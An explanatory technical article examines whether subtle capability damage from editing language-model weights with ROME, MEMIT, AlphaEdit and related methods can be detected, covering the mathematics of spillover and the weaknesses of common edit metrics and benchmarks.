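# Can subtle capability damage from editing the weights of a language model be detected?

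## What is weight editing, and what would count as subtle damage?

A large language model predicts the next piece of a text using its weights, billions of numbers set during training. Weight editing changes some of those numbers directly. Suppose a model still names a country's previous president as the current one. Its developer can train it further on a large body of newer text, which is slow and expensive, or compute a small correction for that fact and add it to one or a few of the model's weight matrices. The same approach can insert facts the model never had or erase ones it should not repeat, such as a private address. In *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024) survey these uses, along with other methods that leave the weights alone and supply the new fact through the prompt or an added memory.

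A language model uses the same weights for every task, so an edit meant to correct one fact may also weaken its arithmetic or its recall of another fact. Whoever made the edit will see this only if they test for it. How well they can test depends on what the edit does inside the network and on how they define damage.

### The MLP layer as a store

A model's weights stay the same from one prompt to the next, while its activations are vectors (lists of numbers) that it computes afresh for each input. Most language models use the transformer architecture, in which each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text. The multilayer perceptron (MLP), also called the feed-forward layer, works on each position separately. It multiplies the incoming vector by one weight matrix, applies a simple non-linear function, multiplies the result by a second matrix, and adds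 the output to a running total that later layers use.

MLPs hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters, and Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed a way to read them. Leaving out constant terms, the layer computes

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = f(xK^{\top})\,V = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

where $x$ is the incoming vector, $f$ the non-linear function, and $k_i$ and $v_i$ are matching rows of the two matrices $K$ and $V$. Each row $k_i$ acts as a key: the better the input matches it, the more of the value $v_i$ goes into the output. The team sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and asked graduate students to look at the 25 text fragments that activated each one most. The students found at least one recurring pattern for every key, for instance fragments about television shows, or fragments that break off in the middle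 of a time range. The entries do not work alone, though. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 entries in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction matched the top prediction of none of its entries.

Most editing methods use a variant of this interpretation. They treat the whole vector of activations between the two matrices as one key. The second matrix, $W$, maps each key $k$ to a value $v$, so that $Wk \approx v$. The key represents a subject, such as "Space Needle", and the value represents the information stored about it. All the pairs share the same matrix, so no pair has its own slot that an editor could overwrite.

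How literally to take the key-value memory view is an open question. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) calls it "one interpretation" of the layer, and *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) cites recent studies suggesting that models encode knowledge redundantly or unevenly. An edit can succeed even if the view is partly wrong, but a promise that the edit leaves everything else unchanged depends much more on the view being right.

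### The main kinds of edit

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) changes a single fact. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts. They gave it prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", added noise to the subject's name so that "Seattle" became less likely, and then restored the original activations one place at a time. Averaged over 1,000 facts, restoring MLP outputs in the middle layers at the last token (word or word fragment) of the subject's name made the correct answer much more likely than restoring attention outputs at the same token. ROME therefore edits an MLP in one of the middle layers. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the editor averages the activations that "Space Needle" produces after various random openings to get the key. An optimiser then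 searches for a value that makes "Paris" the likely answer, with a penalty for changing the model's predictions about what the Space Needle is. The editor then adds a correction to the MLP's second matrix so that it maps the key to the new value. The correction has rank one, meaning that it is the product of a column vector and a row vector.

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduces MEMIT, which writes thousands of facts into a model at once. Like ROME, it computes a target for each fact, but it solves for all of them together and spreads the change over several layers (3 to 8 in the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J). After 10,000 edits with true facts, GPT-J answered 96.7% of the edited questions correctly, up from 26.4%.

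*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tries to keep the correction from changing what the model already knows. It estimates the existing keys from 100,000 facts taken from Wikipedia, then projects the correction onto the directions in which those keys have almost no component. The edited matrix therefore maps the old keys to nearly the same values as before. Those values can still shift slightly, because exact zeros rarely occur in practice and the method treats a direction as empty if the keys' component in it falls below a small threshold. The protection also covers only the kinds of input that the Wikipedia sample represents.

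Other edits remove a direction or component from the weight matrices. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to stop OLMo-2, an open model with seven billion parameters, from reciting training text word for word. They split its MLP matrices into components and ranked these by curvature, a measure of how sharply the model's prediction error responds to a change along that component, averaged over about 20 million tokens of text. The edit deletes the components with low average curvature, because they matter for few inputs and recitation relies on them heavily. Recitation fell and logical reasoning held up, but arithmetic and the recall of facts got worse, although the edit was not aimed at either.

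### How editors score an edit

Five metrics are common in this literature. One example from the MEMIT work, the false fact that Michael Jordan plays baseball, can illustrate all five, though the portability question is added here.

| Metric | Test | What the edited model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Edit success | "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" | Continue with "baseball" |
| Generalisation | "What is Michael Jordan's sport?" | Answer "baseball" to the paraphrase too |
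| Locality | "What sport does Kobe Bryant play?" | Answer as it did before the edit |
| Portability | "How many players does Michael Jordan's team field?" | Draw the consequence: nine, no longer five |
| Fluency | Free text about Michael Jordan | Write varied prose, without repeating "baseball baseball baseball" |

Papers use the same names for these metrics but compute them differently. Datta and colleagues score edit success by the share of target tokens that the model predicts correctly. In the ROME work, on its own dataset CounterFact, an edit succeeds if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, even if it gives some third word a higher probability than both. Locality in the strict sense is the share of chosen unrelated prompts whose answers stay the same, so it falls as much when a wrong answer becomes right as when a right answer becomes wrong. Several papers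 report a related metric called specificity, which measures whether the answers are correct. Fluency measures how varied the two-word and three-word sequences in the generated text are, so it falls when the model repeats itself.

Portability measures whether an edit carries over to aliases of the subject, reasoning from the new fact, and relations read backwards. Edits usually do poorly on it. When Zhang and colleagues used ROME to write false facts about well-known entities into Llama 2 (7B), edit success was 98.6%, portability 55.9% and locality 52.0%. Many of the control prompts in that dataset are deliberately close to the edit, asking for other attributes of the edited subject, so the low locality is less alarming than it looks.

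The formal goal of editing is stricter than any of these scores. Datta and colleagues define it as giving the new answer to the target query and matching the original model on every other query. Taken literally, this means the answer to a paraphrase of the target query must not change. In practice, evaluators have to decide which prompts the edit should affect and then test a small sample of the rest.

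### Damage that the chosen metrics miss

Some damage is obvious without special tests. In the MEMIT paper's comparison, applying 10,000 ROME edits to GPT-J one after another reduced its accuracy on unrelated facts from 27.0% to 0.9%. Subtle damage is a loss of capability that leaves the metrics chosen for the edit within their normal variation. A capability here is what a model can do on a kind of task under reasonable prompting. This definition is deliberately relative, because the same loss can be subtle to one team and obvious to another that picked different prompts.

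Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) give the clearest demonstration in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*. They scored the same edited models on two sets of prompts. The first set came from CounterFact and covered subjects close to the edited one, for example "The native language of Montesquieu is". The second set, CounterFact+, put the edited statement in front of each prompt, as in "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". A model passes if it gives the correct word (French) a higher probability than the word from the edit (English). On the plain prompts, GPT-2 XL passed 78% of the time before editing and 76% after a ROME edit. On the extended prompts, it passed 52% of the time before and 14% after. The added sentence makes the test harder for the original model too, so the effect of the edit is the difference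 between the two models, which is 2 percentage points on the plain prompts and 38 on the extended ones.

Even the two-point gap is larger than the sampling error in that experiment, so "normal variation" has to mean more than sampling error for the definition to be useful. An editor can either measure how much the score changes after a control edit of the same size and in the same place but without the content, or state in advance how large a drop still counts as no meaningful change.

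With newer methods, too, the measured damage depends on the test. Fang and colleagues made 2,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 3 (8B) and compared specificity before and after. On ZsRE, a question-answering dataset, it went from 31.9 to 32.6, which looks like no damage. On CounterFact it fell from 89.5 to 67.9. The two runs differed in the facts edited as well as in the control questions, but the control questions probably explain part of the gap. The ROME paper had already warned that ZsRE draws its control questions from a very large space of facts, while spillover tends to affect neighbouring subjects.

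A model's score can drop because its habit of answering has changed, even if it has kept the capability. For example, a model that used to write out its working may score lower on arithmetic if it now replies with only a number, and asking it to show the steps may restore the score. An edit meant to erase knowledge can likewise change the model's answer without removing the knowledge. Zhang and colleagues count such an edit as successful if the model replies "I don't know" to a question about, say, somebody's address, but the address may well remain in the weights.

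An ability can also be present while the usual prompts no longer elicit it. The Montesquieu example is close to this, because the edited model still favours the right language on plain prompts nearly as often as the original did. Most of the knowledge therefore survives, but adding one sentence about the edited subject is enough to stop the model using it. Here, a capability counts as present if a clearer question or a few worked examples restore the answer, but as lost to users if only further training does, even though the network may retain most of the mechanism behind it.

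Good controls can narrow down the possible causes of a drop in performance. Merullo and colleagues found that their edited model got worse at recalling facts from memory but kept its ability to answer from a passage in the prompt. This suggests that the edit damaged recall itself, and makes it unlikely that the model had merely become worse at reading questions or putting answers into words.

### Four senses of "detect", and three levels of access

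Detecting damage can mean noticing that the weights changed, noticing that behaviour changed, showing that an ability was lost, or locating the cause inside the network. The edit to OLMo-2 illustrates all four. The edit necessarily changed the weights, and the model's behaviour changed in that it recited less. Tests of arithmetic and recall from memory then gave evidence of lost ability. To investigate the cause, the researchers compared how strongly each task's data activated the deleted components with how far performance on that task fell, and found that the two corresponded. This correlation across tasks supports their explanation but doesn't identify the particular computation that failed.

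These claims need different evidence, and none of the first three guarantees the next. Weights can change with no visible effect on answers, and a change in answers, which strict locality measures, can leave every ability intact.

What an investigator can establish also depends on access. An investigator with both the original and the edited weights can easily detect a change by subtracting one file from the other. After a single ROME edit, the difference is zero everywhere except in one matrix. The subtraction shows where the weights changed and by how much, but not whether the model can still do long division, for example. Checking that requires running both models on the same tasks.

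Someone who has only the edited weights, perhaps downloaded from a public site, cannot subtract the original weights from them and must look for traces of the edit. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how the rank-one form of ROME's correction may help identify the edited layer. A customer of an online service typically sees only the model's answers. They can notice a change in behaviour by comparing new answers with ones saved before the edit, but without saved answers they cannot tell new damage from a weakness the model always had.

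## Why does an edit disturb abilities it was not aimed at?

ROME corrects one fact by changing one weight matrix, but the model multiplies that matrix by a key vector for every token it processes. For most of these keys, the edit adds some part of the correction to the output. A short calculation gives the size of that part for ROME and shows when an editing method could avoid the spillover entirely.

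### How ROME spreads a change

Suppose the columns of a matrix $K$ are the keys the layer already uses, and the columns of $V$ are their values. Meng and colleagues treat the existing weight matrix $W$ as the one that minimises the squared error $\|WK - V\|^2$. ROME computes a new matrix $W'$ that maps the edited key $k_*$ exactly to its new value $v_*$ while keeping this error as small as possible.

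Let $\Delta = W' - W$ be the correction and $r = v_* - Wk_*$ the intended change in value. Because $W$ already minimises the error, any correction adds exactly $\|\Delta K\|^2$ to it. ROME therefore has to minimise $\|\Delta K\|^2$ subject to $\Delta k_* = r$. With $C = KK^{\top}$, the method of Lagrange multipliers gives $\Delta C = \Lambda k_*^{\top}$ for some vector $\Lambda$, and the constraint then fixes $\Lambda$:

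$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

The matrix $C$, the covariance of the keys without subtracting their mean, records how strongly the existing keys use each direction. Meng and colleagues estimate it from Wikipedia text. Multiplying the new matrix by any other input $x$ gives

$$W'x = Wx + r\;\frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}x}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

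So every input gets the same change $r$, scaled by a fraction that depends on how $x$ relates to the edited key.

For example, if a layer stores two keys, $(1,0)$ and $(0,2)$, then $C = \mathrm{diag}(1,4)$. If the edited key is $k_* = (1,2)$, then $C^{-1}k_* = (1, \tfrac12)$ and the denominator is $1 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot 2 = 2$. The numerator is $1 - 1 = 0$ for $x = (1,-2)$, so this input receives none of the change, while for $x = (0,2)$ it is 1, so this input receives half of it.

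The edited key is the sum of the two stored keys. Because the layer is linear, changing the value of the sum requires changing the value of at least one stored key, and ROME applies half of the change to each. The input $(1,-2)$ is the difference of the same two keys, so the halves cancel and its value stays the same. Without $C$, the fraction of the change that an input receives would depend on its ordinary dot product with the edited key, and $(1,-2)$ would receive $-\tfrac35$ of the change.

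ROME thus minimizes only the total squared disturbance over the sampled keys. The minimum is $\|r\|^2/(k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*)$, which is never zero when $C$ is invertible. The sampled keys also come from Wikipedia text. If an ability depends on keys that seldom occur there (perhaps those for an unusual programming language), those keys contribute little to $C$, and the formula does little to protect the ability.

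As another safeguard, ROME penalizes changes to the model's predictions about what the edited subject is. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed this penalty in *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification* and made single edits from the ZsRE dataset. Locality went from 98.39% to 98.28% and edit success from 96.22% to 96.20%. By these metrics, at least, the penalty makes almost no difference to a single edit.

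### When exact protection is possible

An editor might prefer to keep the outputs for some keys unchanged, even if the outputs for others then change more. This is possible for a set of protected keys if and only if the edited key $k_*$ lies outside their span, meaning that no weighted sum of them equals it. If $k_*$ is a weighted sum of protected keys, then $\Delta k_*$ is the same weighted sum of the changes in their outputs, which are all zero, so the edit fails. If $k_*$ lies outside the span, let $q$ be the part of it perpendicular to the span. The correction $\Delta = r\,q^{\top}/(q^{\top}q)$ then makes the full edit without changing the output for any protected key.

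In the two-dimensional layer, an editor can protect $(1,0)$ in this way but cannot protect both stored keys.

| Input | Share of the change under ROME | Share with $(1,0)$ protected |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,2)$, the edited key | 1 | 1 |
| $(1,0)$ | ½ | 0 |
| $(0,2)$ | ½ | 1 |
| $(1,-2)$ | 0 | −1 |

Protecting one key has moved the damage to the others. This damage is greater if the edited key lies close to the protected span. If the edited key were $(1, 0.1)$, then $q$ would be $(0, 0.1)$, and the unprotected input $(0,2)$ would receive 20 times the intended change.

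The number of protected keys also matters. In a space of $d$ dimensions, $d$ linearly independent keys span the whole space, so any nonzero edit changes the output for at least one of them. The matrices that AlphaEdit changes in Llama 3 (8B) take keys with 14,336 components, far fewer than the 100,000 facts in AlphaEdit's sample. Unless the keys for those facts lie in a smaller subspace, no edit can protect the whole sample exactly.

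### What AlphaEdit guarantees

Fang and colleagues put the protected keys into a matrix $K_0$ and compute the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^{\top}$. Each eigenvalue is the sum of the squared components of all protected keys along that eigenvector, so a zero eigenvalue marks a direction that no protected key uses. These directions form the null space. A projection matrix $P$ keeps only the part of a correction that acts on them, and it follows that

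$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

This proof holds for eigenvalues of exactly zero. In practice, Fang and colleagues use an eigenvalue cut-off of $10^{-2}$, which only guarantees that the total squared disturbance to the protected keys is at most $10^{-2}$ times the squared size of the projected correction. The protection therefore weakens as the correction grows. AlphaEdit protects facts from earlier rounds of editing even less, because it only adds a penalty for disturbing them.

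For the five layers that AlphaEdit edits in Llama 3, Gu and colleagues report matrices of size 14,336 whose ranks fall short of full by 10, 22, 32, 38 and 43. Only one of these layers supports their claim that the protected subspace has fewer than 20 dimensions out of more than 10,000.

Their appendix also doesn't make clear which matrix they measured. It first describes the projection $P$ as nearly full-rank, which would mean that AlphaEdit can write in almost any direction and protects only 10 to 43 directions per layer. A few lines later it describes $K_0K_0^{\top}$ as nearly full-rank, which would mean that AlphaEdit protects almost every direction and can write in only 10 to 43.

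Fang and colleagues don't report the dimension of either subspace, but their results make the second description hard to believe. They wrote 2,000 facts into Llama 3, and in 98.9% of cases the model then gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. Corrections confined to 145 directions across five layers could hardly store that many unrelated facts. So $P$ is probably the nearly full-rank matrix, and the main text is roughly right about how few directions AlphaEdit protects. The number may be so small because the cut-off is fixed while the eigenvalues depend on the scale of the matrix. For example, dividing $K_0K_0^{\top}$ by 100,000, the number of sampled keys, would leave the true null space unchanged but push many more eigenvalues below $10^{-2}$.

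AlphaEdit may prevent much of the disturbance even though it protects few dimensions, because those are the directions that the sampled keys use most. The weaker components below the cut-off remain exposed, and they may still help the model to tell one fact from another.

The behavioural evidence fits partial protection. After 2,000 edits on CounterFact, Llama 3's specificity was 67.9 with AlphaEdit and 51.6 with MEMIT. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that AlphaEdit and a newer method, CrispEdit, have "largely reduced" side effects. That is a fair description of AlphaEdit compared with ROME and MEMIT, but the edited model still lost more than 20 points on neighbouring facts, far more than the equation above implies.

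The guarantee also requires the method to have found the right token and module, as Suresh and Hariharan (2026) point out in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*. They applied AlphaEdit to several newer models and found that its advantage did not carry over uniformly, which they attribute to architectural assumptions that those models violate.

### Is interference unavoidable?

Gu and colleagues go further and argue that no least-squares edit, a family that includes ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, can protect unrelated knowledge except in a freak case. They consider an objective with one term for making the edit and another for preserving a set of protected keys $k_i$. At the best solution, the gradients of the two terms must cancel. They write these gradients as

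$$\nabla L_{\text{edit}} \propto (W'k_* - v_*)\,k_*^{\top}, \qquad \nabla L_{\text{keep}} \propto \sum_i (W'k_i)\,k_i^{\top}$$

and conclude that the gradients can cancel only if the protected keys are collinear with the edited key, meaning that they point along the same line. Independent vectors in a space of thousands of dimensions almost never do. Hence, they argue, interference is inevitable.

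The argument fails because it uses the wrong gradient for preservation. The expression $\sum_i (W'k_i)k_i^{\top}$ is the gradient of $\tfrac12\sum_i\|W'k_i\|^2$, which penalises any nonzero output on a protected key. Preservation means giving the same output as before, so the penalty should be $\tfrac12\sum_i\|(W'-W)k_i\|^2$, with gradient $\sum_i (W'-W)k_ik_i^{\top}$. This gradient is zero when the outputs on the protected keys have not changed, and the edit gradient is zero when $W'k_* = v_*$. If the edited key lies outside the span of the protected keys, both gradients can be zero at once, so they do not have to cancel each other.

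Preservation is hardest when a protected key is collinear with the edited key $k_*$. A protected key equal to $2k_*$ would receive twice the intended change, and no linear correction could prevent this. In the worked example, the key $(1,-2)$ is not collinear with $(1,2)$, and ROME does not change its output.

Their bound on unintended changes has a related problem. They define the invariant subspace, the set of inputs whose outputs an edit should preserve, as everything orthogonal to the vectors through which the update reads its input. By definition, the update has no effect on these inputs. The inputs to worry about are those whose outputs should stay the same but which are not orthogonal to these vectors.

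ROME leaves the edited layer's output for a key $x$ unchanged only if $k_*^{\top}C^{-1}x$ is exactly zero. There is no reason to expect this for the keys of real text, so in practice nearly every token will get some small part of the change.

The size of this fraction depends on how closely the keys resemble random vectors. If they pointed in random directions after adjusting for $C$, a typical fraction in a space of 14,336 dimensions would be about $1/\sqrt{14{,}336}$, or less than 1%. The same geometry that makes collinearity improbable also makes random keys nearly orthogonal, so unrelated inputs should interfere very little. Real keys are not random, and the fraction is probably larger for inputs that the model represents similarly to the edited subject. This would help explain why spillover tends to affect neighbouring subjects.

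Gu and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they added a preservation term to ROME's optimisation on Llama 2 (7B) to protect five randomly chosen entities. The more weight they gave this term, the more steps the optimiser needed, and with a weight above 0.05 it had not converged after 1,000 steps. This is some evidence that the goals of editing and preservation conflict in a real model, although slow convergence does not show that no solution exists. Their separate finding that answers become less stable under paraphrase after an edit also does not depend on the collinearity proof.

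### Growth over successive edits

The disturbance to any input is a fraction multiplied by $r$, so a larger intended change disturbs everything more. Gu and colleagues tracked the norm, or length, of what they call the "right vector". That name would normally mean the factor $C^{-1}k_*$, which determines how strongly each input is affected. But they seem to have measured the change in value, since they obtain the vector by gradient descent and compare its length with 64, the square root of the width of the layer's *output* in Llama 2 (7B).

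For single edits, the average norm was 2.8 with ROME and about 23 with both MEMIT and AlphaEdit. Over a long series of MEMIT edits, it rose far above 64, the reported typical norm of an activation in a healthy model. A tighter limit on step size (a factor of 0.75 instead of 4) slowed the early growth for all three methods but did not stop it. ROME was the most stable of the three.

They explain the growth as a feedback loop. The editor computes each new vector from the activations of a model that earlier edits have altered, so if those edits have inflated the activations, the next correction will be larger too. Even without feedback, corrections in unrelated directions accumulate. For example, a hundred mutually orthogonal corrections of equal size add up to a total ten times as large as one of them.

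This is a reason to expect AlphaEdit's protection to weaken eventually, since its bound loosens as the correction grows. Suresh and Hariharan tested it on up to 10,000 edits, measuring performance after every thousand. They found that performance was stable up to 3,000 edits, the largest number in the original experiments, and worse after about 5,000. They did not establish that growing norms caused the decline, and the accumulating penalties for earlier edits could also contribute.

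### Why the size of a weight change does not measure damage

*Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) attributes side effects to changing the weights too much. Across 100 single ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, it found that, on average, 80% of the entries in the edited matrix changed by no more than 7.7% of their original value, while a tenth changed by more than 17.1%. Shrinking a given correction reduces its side effects, because the disturbance to every input shrinks in proportion. But size is a poor way to compare corrections made in different places or directions.

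Super weights are an extreme example, because removing just one of these parameters ruins a model. OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, has one in an early MLP. Setting it to zero raises the model's perplexity on a sample of Wikipedia text from 17 to almost 2,900. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a value of 17 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 17 equally likely tokens. The damaged model continues "Paris is in France. Tokyo is in" with "the ocean. The ocean."

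One can repair most of this damage, lowering perplexity to about 25, by training a correction to the row of the matrix that contained the super weight, with all other weights frozen. The correction has a length of about 3.0, compared with about 1.1 for the original row, so the repaired model is further from the original weights than the unrepaired one, and ranking the two by weight distance would favor the worse model.

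Adjusting super weights is not an easy way to improve a model either. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) reports a failed attempt to train only the largest ones, in sets of 100 to 8,192, with all other weights frozen.

Conversely, a correction that acts only on directions no key uses can, in theory, be arbitrarily large without changing any output. The quantity $\|\Delta K\|^2$, which ROME minimises, is a better measure of disturbance because it weights each change by how strongly real inputs use it. In the worked example, where $C = \mathrm{diag}(1,4)$, adding 1 to a weight that multiplies the second component of the key counts four times as much as adding 1 to a weight that multiplies the first.

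Even this measures only what happens at the output of one layer. Later layers may be unaffected by the disturbance or may amplify it. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to expect amplification. A model's internal representations vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along others, so a disturbance that would be negligible along a high-variation direction can swamp the normal signal along a low-variation one. These distortions accumulate over successive edits. The analysis rests on simplifying assumptions and is not meant as a complete description of an edited model. Curvature, which Merullo and colleagues used to choose what to delete from OLMo-2, comes closer to measuring consequences, because it is defined in terms of the model's prediction error.

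### Which facts cause and suffer side effects

ROME's key depends mainly on the subject. When GPT-2 XL processes the last token of "Space Needle" in "The Space Needle is in downtown", it has not yet processed the words that show the sentence is about a location. It will compute much the same key at the start of a sentence about the tower's height or its architect. The edit therefore changes the value by nearly the whole of $r$ in those sentences too, and whether the model can still recall these other facts depends on whether later layers can extract the old answers from the new value.

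We would therefore expect edits to do more harm when the subject has many facts attached to it. Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, using language models whose learned facts they controlled. Their findings suggest that an edit may cause extensive side effects if its subject is related to many objects, or if the model has embedded the subject robustly. An object is the last part of a subject, relation and object triple, such as Seattle in "Space Needle, located in, Seattle".

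They also found that a fact's susceptibility to damage from edits to other facts was closely related to how similar the vectors for the relations were, how densely the objects' vectors were packed together, and how far the edit distorted the model's representations. Density makes sense as a factor because if many possible answers lie close together, a small shift can turn one into another. It is less certain how far these patterns hold in large models trained on ordinary text, since nobody controls what those models learn.

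Facts that seem unrelated to people may have similar representations inside a model. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) argues that correlations between these representations are the main source of unwanted side effects, and that they differ from the way people organise the same knowledge. If so, an evaluator who picks control questions by topic will miss some of the facts most at risk.

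Some of the disturbance may have little to do with the fact being inserted. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) found that ROME and MEMIT edits on very different subjects appear to rely on one shared functional subspace. Suppressing that shared part of the network with a mask made further ROME edits succeed less often. Edits that insert different facts may therefore share side effects.

Broader behaviours overlap too. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) studied refusal (declining a request), sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training) in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It represented each behaviour as a low-rank subspace, a small set of directions in the model's activations, and measured the overlap between two subspaces by averaging the squared cosines of the angles between them. Two single directions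 60 degrees apart, for example, have an overlap of 0.25.

Intervening on one behaviour tended to change another more when their subspaces overlapped more. The effects were also asymmetric, with changes to some behaviours spreading widely while other behaviours stayed fairly isolated. Overlap alone cannot explain this asymmetry, because it is the same in both directions. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* relates the asymmetry to the angle between a behaviour's subspace and the subspace that carries the final decision, such as whether to refuse or comply. Behaviours whose subspaces were closer to the decision subspace had larger effects on others.

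The interventions include steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations while it runs and doesn't change the weights, so the results are only indirect evidence about weight editing. However, ROME's formula is also asymmetric. In the worked example, editing $(1,2)$ passes half of the change to $(0,2)$, but editing $(0,2)$ would pass all of its change to $(1,2)$. The numerator of the fraction is the same in both cases, but the denominator depends on which key the editor chose. An evaluator who finds that editing one fact leaves another intact therefore cannot assume that the reverse edit would be just as safe.

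## What do the usual tests of an edited model miss?

To see whether an edit has disturbed a model's general abilities, evaluators usually run standard benchmarks before and after it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, did this for several editing methods and models, making one edit after another with facts from CounterFact and testing along the way. These are their results for ROME on Llama 2 (7B), in per cent correct:

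| ROME edits | MMLU (exam questions) | GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.9 | 14.4 | 59.2 |
| 10 | 45.7 | 14.5 | 58.6 |
| 20 | 44.2 | 14.9 | 56.3 |
| 50 | 27.0 | 4.2 | 20.3 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 1.6 | 0 |

The scores barely moved for the first ten edits, slipped a little by twenty, and then collapsed. With other methods, they collapsed at different points. Llama 2's scores held steady up to 50 edits with MEMIT and up to 1,000 with PMET, a variant of MEMIT. Li and colleagues concluded that most methods are suitable for updating a few dozen facts at most. A reader could easily infer from this that a handful of edits is safe.

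### What the benchmark scores hide

The bottom row of the table measures something different from the top rows. MMLU questions have four options, so a model that had lost all its knowledge but still picked an answer would score about 25%. Llama 2 is close to that level after 50 edits and far below it after 100, because by then it no longer writes usable answers. Heavily edited models respond to any input with an empty string or random characters, which Li and colleagues call the "muting effect". The score can't show whether the knowledge is still there.

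A benchmark also cannot show much loss if the model did badly before editing. Llama 2 solved only 14.4% of the GSM8K problems before it was edited, so its score had little room to fall even if the edits damaged its arithmetic. On the two safety benchmarks, many of the edited models scored better after 100 edits, which Li and colleagues attribute to how badly the edits had disrupted the models.

Some of their own results contradict another of their conclusions, that editing affects different abilities about equally. If it did, a single broad benchmark would be a decent test for damage to any of them. After 100 MEMIT edits, Llama 2's MMLU score was down by only 1.6 points, but its GSM8K score had fallen by almost a third, from 14.4% to 9.9%. Ten PMET edits to Mistral-7B, another open model, lowered its CommonsenseQA score from 69.5% to 37.9%, but its MMLU score only from 62.3% to 62.0%. An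 evaluator who had run only MMLU would have passed both models. These results come from single runs with a fixed random seed, and the CommonsenseQA drop may be partly due to answer format.

One apparent case of damage from a single edit is probably a mistake. In the results for the chat version of Llama 2, one ROME edit seems to reduce the GSM8K score from 20.3% to 15.3%. However, the scores listed for the edited chat model are nearly the same as those for the edited base model. For PMET, the two models' MMLU scores after 1, 5, 10 and 20 edits match to four decimal places. The scores listed for the edited chat model were most likely measured on the base model. This also weakens the claim that chat models withstand editing better than base models, at least for ROME and PMET.

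Such a benchmark can detect smaller drops in performance if it has more questions. But even a very large benchmark measures only the abilities it tests, in the answer format it uses.

### How an edit gets its score

The metrics made for editing are also flawed, for locality as much as for edit success, because evaluators often score answers with teacher forcing. They feed the model the correct answer one token at a time and check whether it predicts each next token, so an early mistake can't lead the model further astray as it could in ordinary use. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that this practice accounted for much of the reported success of editing. When edited models had to write out their answers unaided, edit success averaged 38.5%, compared with more than 90% in earlier work.

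Gu and colleagues describe an even cruder form of scoring, which checks only whether the first generated token matches. One of their edits was meant to make a model answer "yes" when asked whether the basketball player Klay Thompson had ever changed teams. This scoring counts the edit as a success because the edited model's answer began with "Yes", even though it went on to say that he had spent his entire career with one team.

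The example for locality concerns Thompson's teammate Stephen Curry. Before an edit about Thompson, the model wrote that "The Golden State Warriors" had been Curry's only team. After the edit, it began with the same four words but then credited Curry with a championship won with the Toronto Raptors, and the locality score was still a perfect 1.0.

This example shows how the metric can miss a wrong answer, but not that the edit caused the error. The models in these experiments also generate false claims without any editing. In another printed example, the unedited model's output includes an invented move by Thompson to Brooklyn. Showing that the edit was responsible would require asking the edited and unedited models the same question many times and comparing how often each answers incorrectly.

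### Asking the same question in many ways

Gu and colleagues do something close to this, although they measure how much the answers vary and not how often they are wrong. For each question they write six paraphrases, ranging from a swapped synonym to an elaborate metaphor, and sample five answers to each. A separate model turns every answer into an embedding, a vector placed so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Let $h_i^{(j)}$ be the embedding of answer $i$ to paraphrase $j$, and $\bar h^{(j)}$ the average over the $K=5$ answers to that paraphrase. With $M=6$ paraphrases, they compute

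$$U_{\text{alea}} = \frac{1}{MK}\sum_{j}\sum_{i}\big\|h_i^{(j)}-\bar h^{(j)}\big\|, \qquad U_{\text{epis}} = \frac{2}{M(M-1)}\sum_{j<\ell}\big\|\bar h^{(j)}-\bar h^{(\ell)}\big\|$$

The first quantity measures how much the answers to one wording vary, and the second measures how far the average answer moves when the wording changes. Their mean is $U$, and the reported result is its relative growth, $\Delta U = (U_{\text{post}}-U_{\text{pre}})/U_{\text{pre}}$. A value of 0.35 means the answers vary 35% more after the edit.

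In a check against human judgement, AlphaEdit had an edit success of 96.6% and a locality of 96.2%, yet variability grew by 0.35. After the edit, two annotators' average rating of the answers, on a scale from 0 to 5, fell from 3.90 to 3.50 for the edited questions. For two groups of related questions, it fell from 3.75 to 3.55 and from 3.60 to 2.90. Across three models and three datasets, variability grew in every configuration tested, by between 0.12 and 0.86 for ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit.

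The results support the claim that an edited model can score high on the usual metrics and still give worse answers. They are weaker evidence that $\Delta U$ measures damage.

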